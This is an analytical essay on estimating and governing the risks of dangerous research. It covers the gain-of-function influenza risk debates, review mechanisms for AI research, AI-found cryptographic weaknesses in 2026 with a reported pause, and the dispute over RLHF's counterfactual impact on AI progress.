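For the first term, they used American records of accidents with select agents from 2004 to 2010. There were four recorded infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second-highest of four containment levels. The records cover about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), so the chance of an infection is at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. The true figure is probably higher, because the 2,044 include laboratories at other levels. For a second estimate, they used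 data from the laboratories of NIH's infectious disease institute, where there were three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

For the second term, a simulation of an infected worker gave a 10% to 20% chance that a transmissible flu virus would escape control, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. The third term is based on past flu pandemics, which infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Nobody knows what share of people infected with a new strain would die, so Lipsitch and Inglesby used a range from 1%, for a greatly weakened virus, to 60%, roughly the known rate for H5N1.

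These inputs imply that each laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic and causes an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per year of work. Almost all of this 700-fold range comes from the 12-fold range in the chance of spread and the 60-fold range in the death rate. The article puts the deaths in a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure appears to be an error. A 1% death rate among 24% of 7 billion people means about 17 million deaths, and the estimate of 2,000 expected deaths requires a figure of about that size.

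Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge their numbers. They wrote that the risk might be lower because many of these laboratories exceed BSL3 standards and vaccinate their staff, and because a virus that spreads among laboratory animals may not spread among people. The risk might be higher in countries with weaker standards, and their total left out non-fatal illness and economic losses. They thought the risks of making bird flu more transmissible clearly outweighed the benefits, but expected that other experiments under the pause might be acceptable.

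### A recalculation for one laboratory

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had led one of the H5N1 studies that started the controversy. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), he recalculated the risk for his own laboratory. His main objection was that an average across many laboratories may not describe one with airtight cabinets, experienced staff and workers who handle animals only in pairs. The objection was reasonable, though he had a stake in the result.

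| Term | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | At least 0.2% | Below 0.0001% |
| Spread after an infection | 5% to 60% | Below 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Infection followed by spread | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | Less than once in 33 billion years |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 2 million to 1.4 billion | Fewer, but no figure |

Fouchier reached his figures through a series of reductions, most of them safety measures. Each one divides the risk:

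| Reason for the reduction | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four infections involved a virus, so he assumes fewer than one | 4 | Accident records |
| Ten people use his laboratory, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 | Accident records |
| Better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy |
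| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Assumption |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact instead of about 100 |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

Multiplied together, the reductions come to a factor of about 40 million. The three largest contribute a factor of 100,000, and without them Fouchier's result would be only about 400 times lower than the estimate he was criticising. He gives reasons for all three, but no evidence from real accidents to support reductions that large.

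He also considers the pandemic scenario unrealistic. Doctors may miss mild cases of H5N1, which would make the 60% death rate an overestimate, and no ferrets died after catching the virus through the air.

### Disputed reductions

Lipsitch and Inglesby responded the same day in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objecting first to how Fouchier treated the absence of viral infections. If nobody has seen an event in *n* years, its yearly rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With all 2,044 laboratory-years, this upper limit is about 0.15%, not far below the original 0.2%. The limit should be higher, because *n* should include only BSL3 laboratories that work with viruses, but no public record gave the number of laboratory-years for that group. The same problem applies to the six ferrets that caught the virus through the air and survived,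 since zero deaths among six animals is compatible with a death rate of up to 46%.

Their second objection was that the estimate counted vaccines and prompt treatment twice. Many workers in the accident records already had these protections, so the 0.2% partly reflects them. They also thought that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times.

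The third objection is that several of the reductions, including those for antiviral drugs and quarantine, depend on someone noticing the exposure. The 2014 anthrax accident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was one of three that year in which staff mistakenly sent dangerous material out of high containment. Precautions for workers in the original laboratory would not have protected the people who received it. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites an estimate that 5% to 15% of escapes would go undetected. In Fouchier's calculation, drugs and quarantine together divide the risk by 500. If 5% of exposures go unnoticed, they can't divide it by more than about 20, even if they work perfectly in the other 95%. If 15% go unnoticed, the limit is about seven.

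The same reasoning applies to the whole calculation. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that when a model estimates a risk as low as one event in 33 billion years, the chance that the model is wrong matters far more than the estimate itself.

In *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015), a biosecurity specialist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year for the sake of argument. He multiplied it by a 10% chance of spread and 140 million deaths, and still got 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with that toll. In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) objected that Klotz had given no reason for the 10%. With Fouchier's highest figure for spread,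 0.003%, the same multiplication gives about 0.004 deaths per laboratory per year, or one in roughly 240 years. Klotz's argument therefore depends on the chance of spread.

Fouchier conceded in this second letter that his factor of 10 for better equipment and training needed more analysis, that vaccines weren't readily available for some of the viruses under study, and that safety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory. He maintained that the research should continue. Klotz complained in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015) that Fouchier had never addressed the expected deaths, although Fouchier had rejected two of the inputs used to calculate them.

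### Risk relative to natural viruses

Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for assessors without a personal stake in the outcome. NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which spent eight months on the analysis and released a draft of about a thousand pages in December 2015. The draft covered the same viruses as the funding pause (influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses). Its three parts were a quantitative assessment of accidents, a partly quantitative assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits.

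The accident assessment mostly left out the absolute chance of a pandemic, which the earlier dispute had been about. Casagrande (2016), who led the study, says in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that most laboratory accidents begin with human error, and that even safety equipment fails mainly because people wear or maintain it badly. But apart from records of animal bites, his team found hardly any data on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories. The team had to borrow error rates from other industries, and did not trust them enough to make a rigorous absolute estimate.

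Gryphon instead compared research on a modified virus with the same research on its natural version. Let *a* be the frequency of accidents, *s* the chance that an accident leads to wide spread, and *d* the deaths that follow, with 1 for the modified virus and 0 for the natural one. Then:

relative risk = (*a* · *s*₁ · *d*₁) / (*a* · *s*₀ · *d*₀) = (*s*₁ / *s*₀) × (*d*₁ / *d*₀)

The unknown *a* cancels out if people are equally careful with both viruses. In one of Casagrande's examples, a modified seasonal flu virus is two to three times as likely to escape local control and could kill ten times as many people, so the risk is 20 to 30 times as high.

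An estimate of relative risk can show that a laboratory needs more protection. Gryphon found that an extra system of respiratory protection might offset the added risk of some modified seasonal strains. But a relative estimate does not show whether the research is acceptable, because 30 times a negligible risk may still be negligible. It also depends on the virus chosen for comparison. Gryphon first compared pandemic flu strains with the 1918 virus, which was already so dangerous that few modifications seemed to add much risk. Comparison with a milder virus would have made the same experiments look more dangerous.

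Casagrande thinks the debate lacks an agreed limit on risk. The government was still funding research on natural viruses that posed more pandemic risk than some of the modified viruses it had stopped funding work on. He attributes much of the dispute to differing views of the acceptable baseline. He asks whether a 10-fold or even 100-fold increase from a low level would justify refusing a grant, a question that could not be settled with better accident data.

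Gryphon did include a tentative absolute estimate. According to *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015), Gryphon knew of no infections over 20 years at about 100 laboratories, most of which worked on seasonal flu. It assumed that three infections had gone unrecorded, which would mean one pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years. In this model, an infected worker has a 2% chance of starting a local outbreak, and a local outbreak has a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic, so about 0.4% of infections cause a pandemic.

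Klotz argued that the 0.4% could be 50 times too low because a worker can start a pandemic without an intermediate local outbreak. But dividing the path into two steps doesn't lower the probability if the figure for each step is right. The disagreement is between Gryphon's 2% and the epidemic model Klotz preferred, in which a single infected worker has a 10% to 30% chance of starting a pandemic. Gryphon's figure is for seasonal flu, to which many people have some immunity, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimates for bird flu. Even so, it falls between Fouchier's 0.003% and Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5% to 60%, a range that shows how much the risk estimates depend on what happens after the first infection.

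Later writers have used Gryphon's absolute numbers with fewer reservations. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, takes from Gryphon's report a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in the United States causes a pandemic. It doubles this range to include misuse, then multiplies it by four to include the rest of the world, assuming that a quarter of the research is American. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or one pandemic every 125 to 6,250 years. The estimate is useful for comparing large risks, but it still depends on a guess about unrecorded infections.

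### Benefits and misuse

Reviewers also need a figure for a project's benefits to decide whether it is net harmful. Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed comparing the experiments with other uses of the same money, such as safer flu research or better surveillance. They accepted that the experiments might have unforeseeable benefits, but the alternatives might too, so this possibility favours neither. Lipsitch had earlier argued for something closer to a screening rule. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) cites the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for experiments on people, under which researchers may endanger lives only if no safer method offers the same benefits. Under such a rule, reviewers can reject a project that has a good enough alternative without first agreeing on the size of the risk.

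Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, which makes them far more likely than one from his laboratory. This helps his case only if the research reduces the natural risk, because the risk of a laboratory accident adds to it. One pandemic in 30 years is a chance of about 3.3% a year. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, a laboratory with the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated would offset its own risk only if it reduced a year's natural risk by 0.3% to 3% for every year it operated. With Fouchier's estimate, a reduction of one part in a billion would be enough. Neither side gave a figure for how much the research would reduce the natural risk.

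Uncertainty about the virus affects estimates of both the risk and the benefit of the research. Fouchier argued that a ferret-adapted virus would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would also make the research less useful, because its main purpose was to help health officials recognise dangerous viruses in nature. If only a quarter of the viruses from ferret experiments were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by three-quarters. But three out of four warnings based on those experiments would also be false, and officials would spend money on the wrong viruses. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the mutations that officials treat as a warning sign, so officials who relied on that mutation might have overlooked the virus.

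Gryphon listed the benefits of each type of experiment and asked whether other methods could provide them, but it didn't estimate how likely or how large the benefits were. The clearest unique benefit was in producing seasonal flu vaccines. For pandemic flu, it found few benefits that other methods couldn't match.

Deliberate misuse was harder to quantify, because past accidents reveal little about what a thief or a hostile employee might do. Casagrande describes how Gryphon instead calculated how often misuse would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents. It found that one secret infection of a member of the public every 50 to 200 years would be enough. Such a person could easily start an outbreak because, unlike laboratory staff, they would not be monitored or isolated. Casagrande judged that thefts and similar events had been frequent enough for misuse to deserve as much attention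 as accidents. This judgement is the weakest part of the argument, since a theft doesn't necessarily lead to an infection. The doubling in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* depends on the same comparison between misuse and accidents.

Gryphon assessed the danger of published information qualitatively. Casagrande reports that little added risk remained for influenza, because the methods someone might misuse were already public. For the coronaviruses, the remaining risk was significant, though a lack of suitable laboratory models was limiting coronavirus studies.

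### The advisory board returns to a rule

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had helped to design the study and now had to advise the government. In the May 2016 draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, its working group called Gryphon's analysis thorough and generally well done. The group took fivefold to tenfold or larger increases in risk seriously, but considered twofold increases too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the data. It read Gryphon's analysis as finding little risk from published information on any of the viruses, although Casagrande had called that risk significant for the coronaviruses in February. Because the benefits had no probabilities attached, the group concluded that "no direct comparison of risk to benefit" was possible for a proposed project.

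The group therefore recommended the screening rule on which the government based its 2017 framework. Reviewers would judge any project the rule caught against a set of principles, including that the benefits must justify the risks. The group also said that some studies should not go ahead, but it set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The board met on 24 May to finalise its advice, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016). The government followed that advice in 2017 and lifted the pause that December, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts.

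Gryphon's analysis helped keep the rule narrow. The working group cited it in finding that only some changes to a virus greatly increase the risk, and that several common types of vaccine research do not. But neither the analysis nor the earlier exchange of letters could settle whether the riskiest experiments should continue. In 2023, Casadevall and colleagues wrote that the controversy over the H5N1 experiments "was never resolved". By then, some of the argument had moved from the size of the risk to how officials judge it. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish its reviews before the experiments began and to require approval from senior officials.

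The estimates did identify data worth collecting. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to count accidents separately for each containment level, Casagrande wanted studies of human error in laboratories, and the NSABB group suggested a national system for collecting accident reports. Klotz (2019) argued that new data already warranted recalculating the risk from laboratory-made bird flu.

*Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (2026) proposes a formal reporting standard for pathogen research that funders and journals would enforce. It notes that most laboratory infections are mild because staff receive protection such as vaccines, but that the risk can be higher with new pathogens, as in 1967, when animal handlers caught the then-unknown Marburg virus. Accident rates from familiar pathogens may therefore be a poor guide to experiments that create unfamiliar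 ones. To improve on the 2014 estimate, a reporting system would need to record how many people become infected, how many laboratories do each kind of work, and for how long.

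## Who reviews AI research, and by what procedure

In the United States, dangerous pathogen research must go to a review board, but no comparable rule covers a project like Tracer. The nearest existing body is the institutional review board, the ethics committee that must approve most federally funded research on people. Under section 46.111 of the federal rules, reproduced in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), the board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable compared with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge gained. But the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

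The exclusion stops a board from blocking a study of welfare payments, for example, because its members dislike the policy the results might support. It also means that the value of new knowledge counts in a project's favour, while the harm people might later do with it doesn't count against it. Most of the work on Tracer wouldn't reach a board, because it involves no human subjects. If the team recruited auditors to test the tool, a board might ask whether they had consented and how the team would store their data, but the engineer who uses Tracer to train a stronger model would be outside the board's remit.

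SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on these rules, recommends in *The protection of non subjects from research harm* that boards also identify and try to minimise research risks to living people who aren't subjects. The committee accepts that boards overreaching is a legitimate worry, but doesn't think it justifies ignoring bystanders. The recommendation could protect the family of a volunteer who catches an infection in a trial, but it would do little for people harmed years later by an AI system built using published results.

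### Stanford's condition on funding

Stanford University has tried to fill this gap by making research grants conditional on a review. *ESR* (2021) describes the procedure, called the Ethics and Society Review, which began with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Applicants add a short statement to their proposal about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The institute first chooses proposals on scientific merit. A panel of academics from across the campus then reads the statements of the chosen projects and can ask for changes. The institute withholds the money until the panel is satisfied.

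In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six teams seeking large grants and ten of the 35 seeking small ones to revise their proposals, and eventually approved every project. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the inclusion of affected people in the research, dual use, and whether the data represented everyone. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

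These results show that researchers will tolerate the procedure and that it probably changes some projects. But the evidence for those changes comes from the researchers' own accounts, and nobody compared their projects with similar ones that skipped the review. The panel rejected nothing, so the results also can't show whether it would stop a net harmful project.

The procedure combines a rule with judgement. The rule is that the institute releases no money for any project until the panel approves it. The rest is a discussion of risks, with no common unit and no threshold. Tracer's researchers would have to describe the engineer and propose a remedy, such as releasing the tool only to auditors. They would do this before spending eighteen months building the tool, while the plan was still easy to change. But the panel would not have to decide whether the remaining harm exceeded the benefit,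 and a team with funding from elsewhere could avoid the panel altogether.

### Review at the conference

A scientific conference can impose requirements on researchers no matter who pays them, but only once the work is finished. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, which didn't count towards the page limit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports that official guidance was limited, though it did tell authors what to write if their paper was theoretical and they foresaw no effect on society.

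*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collects all 1,898 statements written under the requirement. The earlier *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences* examines how specific and certain 300 of them were, and whether they described good or bad effects. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 flagged papers went to ethics advisers, and that the conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on conditions. Four rejections are few compared with 1,898 accepted papers, and they don't show that the statements exposed a problem. The conference disclosed little about these rejections, so *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences* says only that the statements could plausibly have played a role in the flagging.

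NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and new ethics guidelines in 2021. That year it conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds, as *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) recounts. ICLR, another large conference, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* follows papers from one submission to the next, whereas most earlier studies looked at a single round of reviews and so couldn't show whether a flag changed the research itself or only the wording of the paper.

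The NeurIPS checklist has changed several times since. In the 2025 version, authors had to say whether their paper discussed positive and negative effects on society, and whether it described safeguards for any model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. Answering "no" was not grounds for rejection, but papers without the checklist were rejected without review. The instructions also limited how far authors needed to look ahead. Someone improving image generators was expected to mention faked videos, but someone inventing a general method for training neural networks did not have to mention that it also speeds up the training of models that fake videos.

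That limit is sensible for a conference with thousands of papers, most of which would otherwise repeat the same warning. But it also excludes most capabilities externalities, such as the general gain in efficiency that the engineer gets from Tracer. A machine learning reviewer would be more likely to count the cheaper training as a merit than as a risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist includes a direct question about this gain, but completing the checklist is voluntary.

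Another weakness is timing, because authors often post papers online before the conference publishes them. Researchers were able to analyse 35 impact statements from NeurIPS 2020 papers that had been posted early. If the Tracer team had already released its paper and code, a rejection would deny the researchers prestige, but the engineer would still have the tool. Review at this stage may still deter people from starting similar projects, though the numbers of flagged and rejected papers can't measure that.

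### Secrecy as an organisation's default

Some AI safety organisations have instead reviewed their own results before anyone outside could see them. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to publish them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave two kinds of reasons: progress in understanding intelligence might also help people build it, and researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share.

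This rule reverses the usual university practice of publishing a result unless someone objects. MIRI kept a result private unless someone made a case for releasing it, which required a rough judgement of benefit and harm. MIRI therefore didn't have to make this judgement about every idea, most of which would produce nothing useful.

At the end of 2020, MIRI said that the research it had begun in 2017, much of it covered by its nondisclosure policy, had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. By 2024, MIRI had put public communication and policy work ahead of technical research. It continued to publish some mathematical work in the meantime, so the nondisclosure policy was never a complete ban on publishing.

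It is hard to say whether the secrecy did any good, because outsiders can't see what MIRI withheld. If the private results were as disappointing as MIRI's leaders thought, publishing them might have done little harm and could have shown other researchers which approaches to avoid. But the leaders couldn't have known in 2018 how the research would turn out, and a policy that guards against a rare, dangerous insight will usually look unnecessary in hindsight, even when it was justified.

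Conjecture's 2022 policy on information hazards sorts projects more finely. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. A private project may be shared with a particular group, such as the company's staff, and a public one with anyone. The company assigns these levels itself and can therefore restrict a project when it starts, long before there is a paper to review. Conjecture published the policy partly so that other organisations could criticise or copy it.

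With three levels, researchers can discuss an idea with a few colleagues without keeping it secret from everyone else or making it public, much as Hobbhahn and Chan advise. But someone still has to predict which level a project needs, and the policy has no method for calculating that. Both organisations also judged their own work. The people who understand the work best therefore make the decision, but they have careers and a reputation at stake, and nobody outside can count the projects they misjudged.

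### What funders ask

Public funders usually ask about the effects of research in a way that encourages applicants to describe benefits. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges every proposal on two criteria, intellectual merit and "broader impacts". *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* points out that the NSF's wording, like that of public funders in Britain and the European Union, stresses benefits and the needs of society. Applicants may mention harms, but they have little reason to do so when they are competing for money. Some funders also ask how a project will practise "responsible innovation". People also disagree about whether scientific peers are the right judges of effects on society at all.

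One NSF programme came much closer to addressing the capabilities externality. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which opened in 2023 with support from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures. A reviewer can apply this screening rule by reading how the proposed method is supposed to work. The rule would exclude a plan to make a model safer just by making it more accurate, the kind of project that Ren and colleagues later called safetywashing.

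Tracer would pass, because its benefit to auditors doesn't depend on making any model perform better. The rule applies to how the safety gain comes about, and the engineer's gain is a separate effect. A funder concerned about the engineer's gain would also have to ask, for example, who else would use the result and how much it would save them. Private funders can ask that informally and turn a project down without publishing a criterion or a reason. This lets a well-informed grantmaker act on a suspicion that would never satisfy a committee, but it leaves applicants and other funders with no record to learn from.

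### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

None of these procedures governed the most prominent recent decision about dangerous AI research. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found flaws in part of the cryptography that secures the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so a software patch can't remove them. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

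Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged those who run the government's most sensitive systems to move to the new methods faster. The agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so it could have an interest in exploiting a weakness as well as in fixing it.

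Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November, the company had results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new post-quantum standards. It sent them to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose such discoveries, and the results were public two weeks later.

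CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why this was reasonable. The new attack needs a large quantum computer, and breaking even the weakest version of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, vastly more than older attacks need. The attack changed a forecast about how security would grow if engineers enlarged the standards in a particular way. CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon, but still recommended moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also asked AI companies to share which systems their models had failed to break and how hard they had tried.

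### The pause and the case against it

The government reportedly went beyond controlling publication. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work.

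VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two anonymous sources who say all three did. They said Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic paused in October. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The same sources say the NSA is considering further restrictions, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

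Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy about a dangerous result but not a slowdown in the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports telling governments early and giving engineers time to repair systems. But people trust today's cryptography because experts have spent decades trying to break it in public. Goldwasser also argues that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making mathematical discoveries, which nobody can assume will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

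The case for a pause depends partly on whether others could find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third group with similar models could too. But both companies have unusually strong unreleased models, and an adversary without such models might have to steal the results, in which case a pause would leave less to steal. In the 1990s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the use and export of advanced encryption programs, which gives some support to Goldwasser's side. However, those programs were already useful products that many people wanted to copy, while only a few people know the methods behind the new findings.

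### Which parts followed a rule

The companies could decide, without calculating anything, to tell the government before the public. Security researchers have long followed a similar rule when they find a flaw in a product, warning its maker before they publish, and it works without an exact estimate of the danger. Anthropic's choices during 2026 also fit a simple rule of screening findings by whether they weaken systems in use. It published the July and November findings, which didn't weaken such systems, but withheld the methods behind the December findings, which did. The company hasn't said that it follows such a rule, and three cases are too few to establish one.

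Even this rule takes some estimation to apply. CIRG had to calculate the resources the lattice attack would require before it could say the attack was impractical. "Not an immediate threat" is a similar judgement about the December findings, but outsiders can't check it without the methods.

How long to keep the methods secret depends on two further estimates. Let *m* be the number of months until the important systems have moved to new cryptography, and *r* the number until an adversary can exploit the weakness. If *r* is smaller than *m*, those systems are exposed for:

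*m* − *r* months

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the move takes 24 months, and that an adversary would need 18 months to find the method alone but only three to use it once published. Secrecy then cuts the exposure from 21 months to six. If the adversary would find the method in three months anyway, secrecy gains nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, which gives one figure for estimating *m*, but many others will take longer. The dates of the two discoveries would help outsiders estimate *r*, but the companies are withholding them. Secrecy also can't fully protect old messages, because the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

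Judging the pause required the hardest estimate, because a pause gives up discoveries that nobody has made yet. The value of those discoveries to defenders depends on which cryptography the research concerns. If defenders are already replacing the old methods as fast as they can, finding another weakness in those methods would add little to their plans but could help a thief. Finding a weakness in the new lattice standards could save defenders from moving everything to a system they would have to replace again. A pause limited to the old methods would be much easier to justify than one on all cryptographic research. The public accounts don't specify which kind the NSA requested.

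## How well estimates of counterfactual impact have held up

The case for keeping the cryptographic methods of December 2026 secret depends on a guess about how long an adversary would need to find them on their own. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published the methods, nobody could have checked that guess, because the adversary would have read the paper. All estimates of counterfactual impact share this difficulty, because they compare two outcomes and only one of them happens.

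If someone estimates that a safety project brought dangerous AI two weeks closer, we can't rerun the decade without the project to check, and even the arrival of dangerous AI wouldn't show whether the estimate was right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days can at least count how many were wet. Without a similar check, very large errors can survive in counterfactual estimates, as with the pathogen estimates that differed by a factor of 40 million.

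Some parts of an estimate are easier to check than others. People usually know within a few years whether a project worked, and records of scientific races give some idea of how soon somebody else would have done the same thing. It is much harder to check how far a result changed other people's behaviour, and harder still to convert that change into months of AI progress.

### RLHF and the $10 billion claim

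The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards more ambitious alignment methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF, and its success made the research look much more dangerous to some of his colleagues.

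Two months later, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that the work had still done more good than harm. He thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more later, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes this passage as an example of the replaceability argument that Conjecture rejects.

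Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a 2020 model that had caused far less excitement. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with most of that effect. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, since the only other capabilities-focused company that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

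Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and made it easy for anyone to try, and the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He said direct comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on examples and the other with RLHF, showed only a modest difference. He thought a model trained on good example conversations would have had much the same effect as ChatGPT, and that people would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

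Habryka said this was probably the crux. He expected good example conversations to be much harder to produce and to give a company less control over what the model said. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because they said controversial things. Christiano replied that they had failed mainly because the underlying models were far weaker.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano believed that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka did not count Schulman as independent, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if Christiano had argued that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at other organisations that had developed without Christiano's influence. Such teams were hard to find, and Geoffrey Irving,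 who had started OpenAI's larger effort to apply RLHF to language models, had taken his experience to DeepMind.

### From dollars to weeks

Christiano first dismissed the $10 billion as far too high. He listed other things that had affected investment, including Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, and the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models). If each got credit on that scale, he argued, the total would far exceed all the variation in AI investment that needed explaining.

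Habryka answered with a calculation:

| Step | Habryka's estimate |
|---|---|
| Total investment in AI in 2023 | $200 billion to $500 billion |
| Variation between years (about 50%) | $100 billion to $250 billion |
| Part that depends on which products succeed (about half) | $50 billion to $125 billion |
| ChatGPT's contribution | $10 billion, or 8% to 20% of the line above |

Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly. On that definition, $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the total, and he was probably happy to accept it. He also corrected his own objection. The effects of independent causes don't add up directly, but their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) do. A hundred independent causes, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, would together typically move it by:

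√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

An effect of $10 billion therefore leaves plenty of room for others of the same size.

Neither of them had measured any of these amounts. Another commenter thought the totals were inflated. To invest $50 billion in a year, they calculated, a technology company would need about 55,000 people, at $300,000 each plus $600,000 each in equipment, and the largest companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. They guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion in 2023. If that were the total, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 20% of it instead of 2% to 5%, and its effect on the pace of AI would be correspondingly larger.

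The two men then had to convert money into time. A simple version of the conversion shows what matters. Suppose that extra investment raises the total by a fraction *f* for *T* weeks, and that each 1% of extra investment makes progress *a*% faster. The time gained is about:

*a* × *f* × *T*

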